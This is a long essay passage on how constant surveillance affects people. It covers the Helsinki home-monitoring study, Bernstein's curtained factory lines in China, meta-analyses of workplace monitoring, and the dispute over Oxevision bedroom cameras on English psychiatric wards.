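In the first days, all the participants worried about the experience. Their reactions levelled off after about three months. At six months one household left, saying that the loss of privacy and anonymity had become unbearable. Over the whole study, the recording caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or anger in eleven of the twelve participants.

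The constant recording did not cause distress as severe as depression or alcoholism, as measured on a standard scale. A person can be miserable at home for a year without reaching that level. CNN went further and claimed that none of the volunteers reported feeling stressed, but the same article described some of them as anxious and enraged.

The household that dropped out left about three months after the group's reactions had levelled off, so even then not everybody could bear the recording. Its departure can't explain the plateau, which came first. But it would make any average for the second half of the year look calmer, because people who had found the recording unbearable were no longer filling in the questionnaires.

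At the six-month interviews, one of the participants' greatest fears was that the public might see the videos. Some worried that the footage would be edited to misrepresent them. They said they would be most unhappy if the footage reached the authorities, their friends or their employers. These fears were more about later audiences than about the researchers, who were the only people supposed to see the footage.

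### Why the computer logs were as bad as the cameras

The researchers had not expected computer logging to disturb people as much as cameras did. Participants particularly disliked being filmed naked or having sex, and they missed the solitude they expected at home. Logging took away the anonymity of their conversations through the computer. Antti Oulasvirta, the lead author, thought the reaction to logging reflected how much of social life now passes through computers.

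People can avoid a camera by going into another room, but they need a computer to write to a friend online, and a monitored computer logs what they do in any room. Some participants went to internet cafés to keep their searches out of the logs.

The finding also matters for how surveillance is measured. A household with logging software but no cameras would score low on the number of channels covered and would look normal to a visitor. Yet its members might feel about as exposed as people with a camera in their living room.

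### Getting used to it, or getting out of the way

The researchers attributed the plateau to what they called behavioural regulation of privacy, an idea close to Altman's, rather than to the more obvious explanation of habituation, in which a reaction weakens as its cause is repeated or continues. Almost all the participants had changed what they did to control what the equipment could pick up. Some hid activities from the sensors, some moved them out of the home, and some gave up a favourite activity.

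Questionnaire scores can easily hide the difference between the two explanations. Suppose a woman does ten things a week at home that she would hate to have on record, and each causes her 5 points of discomfort on an invented scale, for a total of 50. After three months she has moved six of them elsewhere and given up two. She minds the remaining two as much as before, so her weekly total is 10. Her neighbour also does ten such things and has changed none of them, but each now causes him only 1 point of discomfort, so his total is also 10. Their monthly scores would look the same, although only the neighbour has got used to the cameras.

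If something forced the woman to do the other eight things at home again, her discomfort would go back up to 50, and the neighbour's would stay where it was. Something somewhat similar happened in Helsinki. Oulasvirta said that nearly everyone kept the intrusion tolerable, but that the changes "made the home fragile". An unexpected social event could call the new routines into question and sometimes made them impossible. A friend who dropped in unannounced, for example, would not know which subjects the hosts now discussed only outside.

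Visitors upset the households' routines for avoiding the cameras. This favours evasion as the explanation, since people who had stopped minding the cameras would have had no such routines. But Oulasvirta was describing interviews, and nobody tested the explanation by deliberately bringing the hidden activities back into view.

Evasion also depended on having somewhere to go. Helsinki had many places where the researchers had no cameras or microphones, although they could still log participants' phones and customer cards there.

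### "Most simply got used to it"

CNN wrote that most participants "simply got used to it", and added that privacy may not be so valuable after all. The first claim has some support. Ten of the twelve participants said they had got used to the lack of privacy. Oulasvirta and colleagues wrote that people can gradually become accustomed to surveillance "even if they oppose it", and Oulasvirta told CNN that even the participants who were most critical at first eventually adjusted.

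But the same article reports that eleven of the twelve started to seek privacy by hiding activities or giving them up. Since ten people were accustomed to the recording, at least nine of them must also have been avoiding it in these ways. Most of the group, then, were accustomed to a life they had already rearranged around the cameras.

Some habituation probably did take place. The participants couldn't have done all their cooking, eating, sleeping and television watching away from home for a year, so they must have kept doing most ordinary things in front of the cameras. Most likely, they got used to being recorded doing dull things and took many of the sensitive ones elsewhere. The evidence doesn't show how much habituation and avoidance each contributed.

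The second claim, about the value of privacy, is much weaker. People went to a café to use the internet even though they had a connection at home, and some gave up things they enjoyed. A scale for detecting mental illness would hardly register these losses, but they are a fair sign of how much the participants wanted to avoid being recorded.

The absence of serious illness among the participants is only weak evidence against the view that privacy is a need, because they still had a good deal of privacy outside their homes. The study did not test what happens to people who have nowhere else to find it.

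### Twelve volunteers who could leave

The researchers recruited participants through an internet advertisement, which they acknowledged may have biased the sample. People who hate the idea of a camera in the bedroom are unlikely to answer one, so the study probably understates how strongly an average household would react.

Twelve people are also too few to rule out even fairly common harm. If constant recording made one person in ten seriously ill, there would still be about a 28 per cent chance that none of the twelve became ill.

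The study had no comparison group of similar households without cameras. The paper cites a book on seasonal affective disorder, and mood in Finland may well change between October and May even without cameras. It also cites research on the effects of repeatedly giving the same people the General Health Questionnaire, a short screening test for mental distress. Some of the change from month to month could therefore come from the season, or from people's growing familiarity with the questions.

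Participants were free to leave, and one household did, so the year's results mainly describe people who could tolerate the recording. Knowing they could leave may also have made the cameras easier for the others to bear on bad days. Van der Graaf, a prisoner, could not leave and had to stop eating to get his camera switched off for part of the day.

The researchers also had almost no power over the people they recorded. They could not dismiss or punish anyone, or cut off the heating. The participants knew who was collecting the data and why, and the team found that this knowledge made the surveillance seem less threatening. Nancy Wells, an environmental psychologist at Cornell University, told CNN she would expect uncertainty about being observed to cause stress and, over time, harm mental health. The Finnish households had little of that uncertainty, so the experiment barely tests her prediction.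 An inmate who doesn't know whether a guard is watching the screen might fare considerably worse than they did.

### Other homes with cameras

Later research gives some idea of how stable the adjustment is. Tan, Kinnee and colleagues (2022), in *Critical-Playful Speculations with Cameras in the Home*, asked 16 people in ten American households to do filming exercises at home over six weeks. In the first weeks many felt self-conscious. A husband, Nathan, held back affectionate gestures towards his wife during a half-hour recording, and another participant, Christine, talked less than usual even though the camera wasn't recording sound. When Nathan's wife filmed him watering the plants, he put on what Goffman would have called a performance, pretending to jump into the swimming pool to get over his embarrassment.

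Many of them became more comfortable as the study went on, as habituation would predict, but their awareness of the camera could return. Hannah, one of the participants, said she would forget it, remember it and forget it again, and that it "goes through phases". A person can therefore truthfully report being used to a camera and still become suddenly aware of it the next day. These participants mostly decided for themselves when to film, and ten of the 16 already owned a smart home camera, so they had far less to get used to than the households in Helsinki.

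People may also stop complaining because they think it is pointless. In *User Perception of Smart Home Surveillance*, a review of 68 studies, Percy-Campbell, Buchan and colleagues (2024) found that many people kept using smart speakers and similar devices despite worrying about privacy. Some avoided sensitive subjects near a device or kept it out of certain rooms, much as the Finns did. Others told interviewers that nothing could be done. The review calls this mixture of mistrust and powerlessness "privacy cynicism" and treats it as a way of coping. Resigned people may behave just like those who have grown used to a device, but they would still switch it off if they thought that would make a difference.

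Resignation is a less convincing explanation in the Helsinki study, because participants could have the cameras removed by dropping out. It may explain more about ordinary smart homes, but the evidence there is skewed. The reviewers were studying users' views, so they excluded studies of people without such devices, some of whom may have refused to buy one because they object strongly to being monitored.

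Domestic workers are closer to inmates, because they can't easily leave and someone else owns the cameras. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) reports interviews with domestic workers in the United Kingdom, who described having little or no control over their privacy in their employers' homes. A live-in nanny from the Philippines, who had worked in a house with cameras in her bedroom, said, "They treated me like an animal." Many of the workers saw benefits in cameras. One proposed a compromise similar to what the Finnish participants had found for themselves, a "privacy zone or break area" that the devices could not cover without the workers' consent.

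*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) comes closest to testing what happens when people lose such ways of avoiding monitoring. It compared the situation of smart-home workers in 2022 and 2025. In 2022, workers still had physical ways to opt out of the monitoring. By 2025, formal regulation had made surveillance a normal household standard, and those options were gone. Three more years had not made workers comfortable with the cameras. "They are judging everything I do," one said. Because they could no longer avoid the cameras, they acted for them, which the paper describes as "performative adaptation rather than genuine privacy".

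This fits the evasion account better than the habituation account. But employers also used the data to judge how well and how reliably people worked, which the Helsinki researchers never did. The workers may have kept up their performance because they could not get out of the cameras' view, or because their jobs depended on what the cameras recorded.

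## Factory workers behind a curtain

The domestic workers who put on an act for their employers' cameras mostly did so alone, but dozens of people on an assembly line face the same managers and can agree on what to show them. In *The Transparency Paradox*, the management researcher Ethan Bernstein (2012) studied how workers did this at a huge phone factory in southern China, then tested what happened when some of them no longer had to put on a show.

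Bernstein uses the pseudonym Precision for the company. The plant employed 14,000 people and could make up to two million phones and similar devices a week. Its managers wanted to see everything, and they had a clear view across floors several football fields long. Workers' hats were coloured by rank, and whiteboards and computers showed each line's hourly output.

Bernstein was a conspicuous foreigner and could not join a line himself, so he placed three Chinese-born undergraduates there as ordinary recruits. Only three senior managers knew who they were. The students worked on the lines for eleven days and slept in the factory dormitories, so they saw more of the workers' lives than Goffman saw of his patients' lives, since he did not sleep on the wards. During breaks they went to an office on another floor and recorded what they had noticed. Bernstein had taught them how to observe without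 telling them what to look for.

### Tricks the managers never saw

The other workers soon taught the students how to behave when a manager came into view. One task was to fit circuit boards with covers that carried bar-code stickers. The official method was to peel off one sticker at a time, fit each cover with both hands, and later take every board out of its rack to scan it. The workers preferred to scan the codes while the stickers were still on the roll, then stick them on with one hand. One student estimated that this made applying the stickers at least four times faster. When a supervisor hovered nearby, her trainer went back to the slow method.

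Some workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves to handle small parts more easily. Lines also put two people at stations meant for one, and sent the extra people to a rest area when an important visitor came. A student noticed that the man who filled in her line's whiteboard wrote 240 every hour without looking at the computer's count.

Junior supervisors acted as lookouts, and the workers who delivered materials passed on news of who was coming. The open floor helped them, because anyone could spot a manager's hat from far away. Stateville's glazed tower had the same flaw, since prisoners could see which way the guard was facing. At Precision, workers slowed down when an outsider came near and sped up again once the outsider had passed.

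Workers hid better methods from an employer who wanted more output because managers who caught someone using an unofficial method would blame it for whatever was going wrong on the line. To persuade them otherwise, a worker needed data she didn't have, and she had the same task to do 2,400 times before the end of the shift, so hiding the method was less trouble. Workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they had no bonus to protect, and the students saw no punishment worse than a warning. One worker described the hiding as the "privacy" they needed to keep production moving, and the researchers adopted her term.

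One line leader said the best ones worked by "keeping one eye closed and one eye open". They ignored the tricks when a superior was present and watched them openly when only the team was there. The prison guards Sykes studied had overlooked minor offences because they too depended on the people they supervised.

The workers said their methods caused no problems with quality or safety, but they were judging their own work. One tried to teach a student to inspect two phones at once, and stopped only because a colleague objected that the student was new and might make mistakes.

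### Five months behind a curtain

Bernstein returned the next year with two new students. He studied 16 lines that made nearly identical USB data cards. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, for a total of 32 crews. He chose two lines at random for the experiment, so he could compare four crews working under the new conditions with the other 28.

Bernstein had meant to test the effect of making work more visible. To keep one experimental line from influencing its neighbour, he had the factory hang a curtain between them, and workers joked that it was there to quarantine people with swine flu. Then a worker told the student beside her that it would be nice to have curtains all the way round, because they could be so much more productive. Bernstein decided to test her idea instead. From the end of June to the end of November 2009, the two lines ran inside something like the curtain around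 a hospital bed.

He measured output in defect-free units per hour, so a line could not improve its score by turning out more cards that failed their tests. The averages, rounded to whole units, were:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtained lines, both shifts | 216 | 240 | +24 |
| Other lines, both shifts | 219 | 218 | −1 |
| Curtained lines, day shift | 220 | 233 | +13 |
| Other lines, day shift | 219 | 215 | −4 |
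| Curtained lines, night shift | 212 | 247 | +35 |
| Other lines, night shift | 219 | 221 | +2 |

The curtained lines gained 24 units an hour, but some of that might have happened without a curtain, for example because everyone was getting more practice. The lines without curtains lost one unit an hour, so the estimated effect of the curtain is 24 minus −1, or 25 units an hour, about 12 per cent of what the curtained lines had been making.

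The size of the effect depends on the calculation. When Bernstein allowed for lasting differences between individual lines, the estimate fell to between 15 and 17 units, or 7 to 8 per cent. Because a line's daily figures are not independent of one another, he also compared a single average for each line before the curtains with one after, which gave a statistically significant effect of 21 units. His summary, a gain of as much as 10 to 15 per cent, is therefore at the high end. With only two curtained lines, chance in which lines were selected may also have affected the result.

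### Was it only the novelty?

People sometimes work harder simply because they know someone is studying them. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after the American factory where researchers first described it. The new curtains might have made the chosen workers feel special, particularly since one of them had suggested the idea.

Bernstein's main check was the night shift. The night crews worked inside the same curtains but believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, a rumour he had not started and did not correct. If the gain had come from feeling special, it should have been smaller at night, but it was much larger.

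This check is less reliable than it sounds, because the crews swapped between days and nights about once a month. A crew that moved to the day shift would presumably have learned that nothing special was happening there. Bernstein followed each group through the swaps and found that the original day and night crews had both improved by more than 20 units. The lead also lasted for five months, which is a long time for a novelty effect.

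The obvious next test was to take the curtains down and see whether output fell, but the factory would not allow changes during its busy season, and afterwards most of the lines were due to close or change. The experiment therefore shows the effect of giving workers some privacy, but not of taking it away again.

### What the workers did with it

The workers gave three reasons for the improvement and thought them about equally important. They could deal with small problems as they arose, try new methods before having to defend them, and work without interruptions or hiding.

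Before the curtain was hung, a blockage on one line drew managers at once, and then everyone waited two hours for the right engineer to authorise a repair. Behind the curtain, workers moved to whichever station had fallen behind. In slack periods they learned each other's jobs, which would have attracted attention on the open floor. The software was in English, so most of them couldn't read its error messages and had to stop and wait for an engineer, even if the message only told them to try again. On the first day behind the curtain, a junior supervisor asked everyone to copy down the messages they didn't understand. He got an engineering manager to translate them and posted the translations beside the computer.

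The students counted 16 new methods that the workers tried in the first week. Some were old ideas that the workers hadn't had a chance to try before. Not all the changes helped, and output on the curtained lines became more variable, but analysts didn't mind because it was also higher.

Managers could still walk in, but they came less often, and a larger share of their visits had a good reason. People with little to do stopped wandering over to chat and play with the data cards. The curtain made it harder to see a manager coming, so the workers left through the back or the sides, and any movement at the front meant a visitor.

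### Privacy for a group

Several dozen people worked together inside the curtain, so it gave none of them solitude. They could see more of what their colleagues were doing than before, because nobody had to disguise it any longer. The curtained lines also became the loudest on the floor. In Goffman's terms, the whole team shared a backstage that was closed to managers.

They were also happy to have their output measured. They moved the whiteboard, with its tidy hourly numbers, outside the curtain and put the true running count on screens inside. Later they asked for a bigger screen. The company's computers had recorded that count all along, so managers could no longer see how the workers made the cards but still knew how many they made. The Finnish households found computer records of their activity about as disturbing as cameras, but those records captured conversations and searches, while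 the factory's captured a number that the workers were proud of.

Bernstein says a group can keep something private by using a wall or curtain to stop outsiders from seeing it, or by using signals and pretence to stop them from understanding it. The American prisoners in Hanoi could not keep the guards from listening, so they used a tap code. Codes and lookouts take effort, and Bernstein argues that a group will usually give them up if it gets a wall. The reverse happened at Precision, where workers turned to pretence after managers removed the walls.

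A group's privacy can leave its members exposed to each other. Bernstein cites a study of supermarket cashiers who worked faster when a faster colleague could see them, which shows that being watched by peers also affects behavior. A worker who wanted to rest, or who disliked the others' shortcuts, may have been no freer inside the curtain than outside it.

### Electronic monitoring in other workplaces

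*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis that pools 233 results from earlier studies, covering 70 groups of people. Monitored workers had slightly lower job satisfaction (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly higher stress (0.11), but monitoring had no detectable relationship with performance (−0.01). If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that roughly 55 of every 100 monitored workers were in the more stressed half of the staff, compared with 45 of every 100 others.

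Monitored workers were also slightly more likely to loaf, waste the firm's resources or mistreat colleagues (0.09). They may have been retaliating, or firms may install monitoring where people already behave badly.

The other meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), differs on performance. It covered 17,512 people in 73 groups and found a stronger link with stress (0.19), none with job satisfaction, and a small positive one with task performance (0.11). Monitoring without a stated purpose brought no such gain. These figures are preliminary, because the team later published a revised analysis as *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2022). An older meta-analysis by Carroll (2006) also found better performance under monitoring, but it looked only at monitoring used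 to give workers feedback.

Monitoring seems to be more strongly linked to stress when it comes with feedback. In the studies Siegel and colleagues pooled, the correlation was 0.27 when the monitoring system gave workers feedback and about zero when it did not. It was about zero in laboratories and 0.16 in workplaces. One of the laboratory experiments had students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and they had little reason to care what the record showed. Being recorded may therefore bother people mainly when someone uses the record to judge them. But most of the workplace studies only compared already monitored workers with unmonitored ones, and firms may monitor more stressful jobs, such as those in call centres, more heavily.

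These averages don't contradict Bernstein's result, because most of the pooled studies measured the effect of having electronic monitoring, and every line at Precision had it, with or without a curtain. The averages also don't show whether workers mind being monitored by a program less than by a human boss, which other experiments have tested directly.

### From the factory to the locked ward

The workers at Precision lived more like inmates than most employees do. They slept and ate on the company's site, and some shifts lasted twelve hours. But they were paid and could quit. About 6 per cent of the line workers left every month, and fewer than half of those on the lines Bernstein studied came back after the Chinese New Year holiday.

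The workers also wanted much the same thing their employer did. Missing the target meant trouble for everyone, and the fastest line won the others' admiration, so when managers stopped watching, the workers used the freedom to make more data cards. Prisoners and guards have no comparable target. Men behind a curtain on a prison landing might talk, trade drugs or beat somebody up, and no measure of output would show which. Factory workers don't always share the firm's aims either. Bernstein cites the sociologist Donald Roy, who found that machinists in the 1940s deliberately held down their output. They did this even more when managers were in sight, so closer watching didn't solve that problem either.

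The finding about what watchers learn probably transfers better. If keepers penalise every departure from the rules, the people they watch have a reason to act obedient, and the keepers can end up with a false picture of the place they run. The workers could put on this act only because they saw the managers coming. Under a ceiling camera that someone checked, they would have had to use the slow method all day or risk getting caught. *The Transparency Trap* (Harvard Business Review, 2014), Bernstein's account of his research for managers, warns that people who feel exposed sometimes stop experimenting altogether. An inmate might likewise never start a friendship or try drawing, and nobody in the institution would record the loss.

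Bernstein measured output and did not test whether the curtain made anyone healthier or less anxious, though the workers said it made them feel more like a team. A curtain shared with other prisoners would not have been enough for someone like Zack at Wellingborough, who hid his crying from them as well as from the staff.

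## Cameras in the bedrooms of English psychiatric wards

On a psychiatric ward, a patient who wants to be out of sight usually has to go to her bedroom. In many English hospitals, the bedroom now has an infrared camera, part of a system called Oxevision. Channel 4 News' *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny* reports that half of England's National Health Service (NHS) mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these hospitals, use it. Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, puts the figure at around 40 per cent.

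Many of the patients are detained under the Mental Health Act and cannot leave, but the nurses who watch them are responsible for keeping them alive and hope to send them home.

### What the camera does

The equipment is a white box high on the wall, often directly above the bed. Software tracks the patient's movements and alerts staff if she leaves the room, for example, or spends a long time in the bathroom. It also estimates her pulse and breathing rate from the video. When the makers demonstrated the system to Channel 4 News, a screen marked each bed green, yellow or red. Selecting a patient showed video of her for 15 seconds while the software took her pulse.

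Accounts differ on how clear the video is. Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024), in *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, say that the video is blurred when staff answer an alert, but do not say that it is blurred when staff take a pulse. Dewa, Broyd and colleagues (2023), in *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients*, say that staff can see unblurred video only in exceptional circumstances and with express permission.

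The camera also records continuously, even when no one is watching. Oppenheim reported in *NHS must stop filming mental health patients in bedrooms* that the system kept the video for 24 to 72 hours. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, says that many patients never learn of the recording, and that the maker first conceded it at a public hearing in October 2025. The maker agreed there that filming a patient all day could possibly be "a very significant invasion of privacy", according to the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*.

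Nurses see each patient only briefly during night-time checks. One cost model that Griffiths and colleagues summarise assumed about 11.5 checks per patient per night on an ordinary acute ward, at 23 seconds each. That is about four and a half minutes, or 0.6 per cent of a twelve-hour night, close to the 0.5 per cent calculated earlier for Bentham's inspector. The model assumed that nurses using Oxevision would spend 41 per cent less time on these checks, so they would see even less of the patient while the software monitored her all night.

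### Checks through the door and constant observation

Nurses watched patients closely long before bedrooms had cameras. At Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital in southern England, staff look through a window in the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes. At night they shine a light in to make sure the patient is breathing. Patients can come to harm between checks, and can also be harmed by them. Dewa and colleagues cite research linking the checks to insomnia, agitation, aggression and suicidal behaviour.

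When a patient seems to be in serious danger, a member of staff may stay with her the whole time. This is called constant or one-to-one observation, and it takes a lot of labour. In one cost model for psychiatric intensive care wards, the assumed average was 7.4 hours per patient per day. Dewa and colleagues note that, in earlier studies of life on the wards, patients were troubled by their lack of privacy and by the unequal power between them and the staff.

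But a nurse in the room can also talk to the patient. Priya Singh, a solicitor for bereaved families, told Channel 4 News in *The mental health patients being monitored by controversial camera system* that knowing a patient is moving around isn't enough, because somebody has to go in and ask whether she is distressed.

From October 2021, staff on an Essex ward first kept a patient known as Miss B under one-to-one observation, then let her be in her room on her own, with Oxevision monitoring her. In *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring* (Woodward), she describes the second arrangement as "never being alone, but also no-one's there". Van der Graaf, in a filmed cell in the Netherlands, was also alone without privacy.

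### Twelve patients at Broadmoor

The most careful study of patients' views on Oxevision comes from Broadmoor, where Dewa and colleagues interviewed twelve patients and twelve staff in private rooms. Two patients helped write the questions. All twelve patients interviewed were men, and on average they had been in the hospital for nearly three years.

Most patients preferred the camera to the physical checks, which they found annoying and which woke them at night. Some felt safer knowing that someone might step in if their health got worse, and a few found the camera a comfort in seclusion, where they had little contact with anyone. But they were comparing the camera with having a light shone in their eyes, not with being unwatched in their rooms. Staff also kept up the physical checks after the cameras were installed. Most patients couldn't see why, but most staff thought the checks should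 continue, partly because the system was not always accurate.

Other patients disliked what they called "big brother syndrome". One had told a friend that staff couldn't see him in his room. When he learned that they could, he worried that they might have seen him praying. Some men slept under the covers, changed their clothes in the bathroom or masturbated in the shower. A few newcomers had blocked the camera with wet tissue. None of the twelve fully understood how the system worked, and one thought it involved lasers.

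Many said they had stopped noticing the camera. One told the interviewers that "it don't bother me" and that it was just part of his room, but he also said that he always got changed in the bathroom and was quite conscious about it. The Helsinki households had likewise grown used to cameras while keeping certain things away from them. The men at Broadmoor may also have been resigned, since they thought nothing they said would get the cameras removed.

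The sample probably leans towards acceptance. Ten of the twelve patients were on rehabilitation wards, and the researchers interviewed only people who could consent and were safe to meet. Men who complained about the camera tended to be newer to the hospital. The study included no one like a frightened woman in her first week on an admission ward, who might give very different answers.

### Women who had reason to fear a camera

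At Rosewood, a women's unit in north London, patients and staff complained that constant filming was harming survivors of sexual abuse. Oppenheim reports that the system's maker offered to modify it, but the trust ended the trial because it thought some patients would still feel uncomfortable.

Sophina Mariette, a former patient, writes in *Surveillance is not 'safety'* that she felt "unsafe, uncared for, scared and alone". She told Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?* that the camera was the first thing she saw on waking, and that she was too scared to sleep properly. Cameras can therefore keep some patients awake even if they spare others the nurse's torch. These women came forward because they had suffered, so we can't infer from their accounts how common such reactions are. But they describe a danger that could easily have gone undetected in the all-male Broadmoor sample, and that matters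 on wards where many patients have a history of abuse or already fear that someone is spying on them.

### Does it make patients safer?

Griffiths and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of surveillance technology on psychiatric wards, including ordinary video cameras and cameras worn by staff. They rated half of the studies as low quality and found too little evidence that the technologies improved safety or cut costs. Nine studies dealt with camera systems like Oxevision, and all nine used Oxevision itself. Eight were low quality and reported conflicts of interest, such as funding from a technology company or authors who worked for one. They rated the ninth, the Broadmoor study, as high quality, but it measured opinions and couldn't show whether the system prevented harm.

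The Care Quality Commission, England's health and care regulator, paid for another review, *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025). The review drew on 68 documents and 11 interviews, many of them from people with a stake in the argument. Its evidence on self-harm came mostly from one study, which found a 44 per cent relative reduction in bedroom incidents on two wards with Oxevision compared with two without.

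Self-harm fell by 22 per cent on the wards with cameras, a smaller drop than that figure suggests. The rest of the effect comes from the comparison wards, where self-harm must have risen. This kind of comparison is legitimate, because self-harm might also have risen on the camera wards without the cameras. But there were only two wards in each group, so the arrival or departure of a few patients who often hurt themselves could produce a large difference. Some former patients also told the regulator's reviewers that the technology could increase the risk of self-harm or change the form it took.

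Patients in the same study could refuse the camera system, and if they did, it stayed off in their room for their whole stay. Consent rates were 67 per cent on the women's ward and 76 per cent on the men's.

The maker says Oxevision was never meant to replace nurses. Griffiths and colleagues found it unclear how this fits with the aim of saving money. One industry-funded cost study estimated that the system would save an average acute ward about £123,000 a year, before deducting its own cost of about £29,000. About £103,000 of the saving would come from fewer hours of one-to-one observation. Some patients would be glad to have the nurse out of the room, but others would lose the person they talked to, and the estimate does not include that loss.

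### An argument in *BMC Psychiatry*

Porter and Edwards, who describe themselves as mental health service survivors, replied to the Broadmoor study in *Surveillance is not safety*. They welcomed research into patients' views but objected to what they called significant omissions about whether Oxevision was safe and legal. In May 2026 the journal published an answer by Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues, *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"*.

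Dewa and colleagues deny having recommended that Oxevision replace in-person checks, and say they only suggested a pilot study comparing the system with and without those checks. But in such a study, some patients would have the camera and no checks, at least for a while. That might be reasonable to test, given how badly the checks disturbed sleep. It would also be risky, because patients and staff at Broadmoor described a man who had died in a room with the system. One patient believed he had been in its blind spot.

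The critics also objected to the paper's account of staff reassuring patients that the camera did not record them all the time. Dewa and colleagues reply that they had to report what people told them. That is partly fair, but they repeated the reassurance in their original paper without correcting it. If the camera did record round the clock, as the maker later conceded, staff had calmed some patients with a false claim, and patients who find this out have good reason to distrust later reassurances.

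Dewa and colleagues say they sought ethical approval, but official guidance classed the work as a service evaluation, not research, because the hospital was already using the technology. They add that everyone interviewed gave informed consent. Consent to an interview is separate from consent to the camera, and most of the patients said they had no choice about how staff watched them.

### Consent and Miss B

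Miss B said that nobody asked for her consent to Oxevision, and that staff refused to switch it off when she asked. They gave her contradictory answers about whether it was recording. In April 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the NHS, partly upheld her complaint. According to Williamson, the ombudsman found that the Essex trust had failed to seek her consent, inform her adequately, turn the camera off when asked and keep proper records of how it used the system in her care. The trust apologised and had to pay her £925.

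The ombudsman concluded that the lack of openness had made her anxiety worse and undermined her trust. That finding doesn't show how she would have felt about a camera that staff had explained honestly and she had agreed to. Rachel Harger, a lawyer for the campaign group Stop Oxevision, argues that consent would not be enough. In her view, patients can meaningfully consent only to something with a clear clinical reason, and otherwise asking them becomes a formality.

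Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (2026) reports that the trust admitted its staff had relied on patients' "implicit consent". A patient who says nothing about a camera may have agreed to it, but she may also not know what it is, or be afraid of seeming difficult to the people who decide when she can go home.

A mental health worker whom Channel 4 News calls Loretta had persuaded her employer to change its rules on Oxevision. She later fell ill and was detained as a patient herself, and she says staff used the system on her after she had said no. The manufacturer told the programme that it fully supported explicit consent, but that it only made the technology and did not tell hospitals how to use it.

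In February 2025 NHS England issued national principles for such technology. Wilkinson (2026) explains in *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* that hospitals should always seek consent from patients who are able to give it, and should never apply the technology to a whole ward as a blanket measure. NSUN called the recommendations vague and light-touch, and complained that they never name Oxevision.

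### The evidence to the Lampard Inquiry

The Lampard Inquiry is a public inquiry into the deaths of about 2,000 people under mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. Lawyers for the families told the inquiry that five patients of the Essex trust had died by suicide or unexpectedly within two years while Oxevision was monitoring them, according to UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards*. One was 16-year-old Elise Sebastian. Staff had silenced the system's alarm. The mother of another patient, Sophie Alderman, said in LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients* that her daughter feared being spied on and that the camera invaded "the only relatively private space" she had on the ward.

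The company, now called LIO Health, says the system flagged 935 incidents involving ligatures and 436 other self-harm incidents on Essex wards alone. Its head of patient safety, Laura Cozens, told the inquiry that the existing evidence does not prove Oxevision ineffective or unsafe.

Neither set of figures shows whether the system saves lives. A count of alerts doesn't show how many of those patients a nurse would have reached in time anyway, or how many emergencies the software missed. The number of deaths doesn't show that the camera caused them, since staff use it on people already at high risk. But Elise Sebastian's death shows that constant monitoring by software doesn't protect a patient if nobody responds. The families' lawyers argue that the system makes such failures more likely, because staff come to depend on it instead of going to see the patient.

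The inquiry also asked trusts elsewhere how they had used Oxevision. The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* sets out four quite different histories:

| Trust | Where it used the cameras | Consent | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North East London | Bedrooms and seclusion rooms | At first not required; later opt-in for bedrooms | Ended in most wards, kept in seclusion rooms and for people the police bring in |
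| Oxford Health | Bedrooms and seclusion rooms | Opt-in, with exceptions | Expanding, to 25 of 26 wards |
| East London | Seclusion rooms only | Not always sought | Still in use |
| South London and Maudsley | One seclusion room and a unit for a single patient | Not sought | Stopped in 2022, when it no longer needed or used those rooms |

North East London considered renewing its contract in 2025 and commissioned a review first. The review found too little evidence that the system achieved its aims, and little evidence that patients' consent had been informed and free from coercion. Oxford Health reported generally positive feedback from patients and staff, but it had lost some of its clinical computer systems and could not measure the results properly. The two trusts considered different evidence, and neither had a good trial to rely on.

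Both trusts, like East London, gave patients in seclusion the least say over the cameras. East London argues that these patients are often too distressed to discuss consent and that asking could delay safety checks. But they are locked in alone, so they cannot leave if the camera frightens them.

When the inquiry held hearings on Oxevision in July 2026, its chair, Kate Lampard, was considering whether to make interim recommendations about the system. The families' lawyers wanted her to call for psychiatric wards across the country to stop using it. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, had opened a separate investigation into the company.

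### The bathroom door

Most of what patients could still keep private happened in the bathroom, which the camera does not cover. Loretta dragged her mattress in there to sleep, although the shower came on every couple of hours and soaked her. Wilkinson reports that other patients have also slept in bathrooms or corridors to avoid the bedroom cameras.

But the software tracks how long a patient has been out of view. Miss B said that staff would come in while she was showering and ask her to hurry up, because they were getting "loads of alerts". The camera couldn't see her in the bathroom, but she had only a few minutes there before someone might walk in. Staff have a serious reason to check, since a patient may collapse or hurt herself behind the door. One man at Broadmoor wanted the sensors extended to the bathroom because he would feel safer.

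In the bedroom, a patient could hide under the covers, as some of Goffman's patients did, but a program could now estimate his pulse while he lay there, which none of the strict prisons had measured. A fast pulse could come from fear, fever or press-ups, so a nurse would still have to ask him about it. The system also records no sound, so if staff opened the video while the Broadmoor patient was praying, they could see him but not hear what he was praying for.

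## Human and machine watchers compared in experiments

Most of the men at Broadmoor preferred Oxevision's camera to a nurse with a torch, but the torch also woke them, so their preference is poor evidence that people mind being watched by machines less than by humans. In an experiment, researchers can keep the room and the task the same and change only the watcher, or only what people believe about the watcher.

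### Watched from the next room

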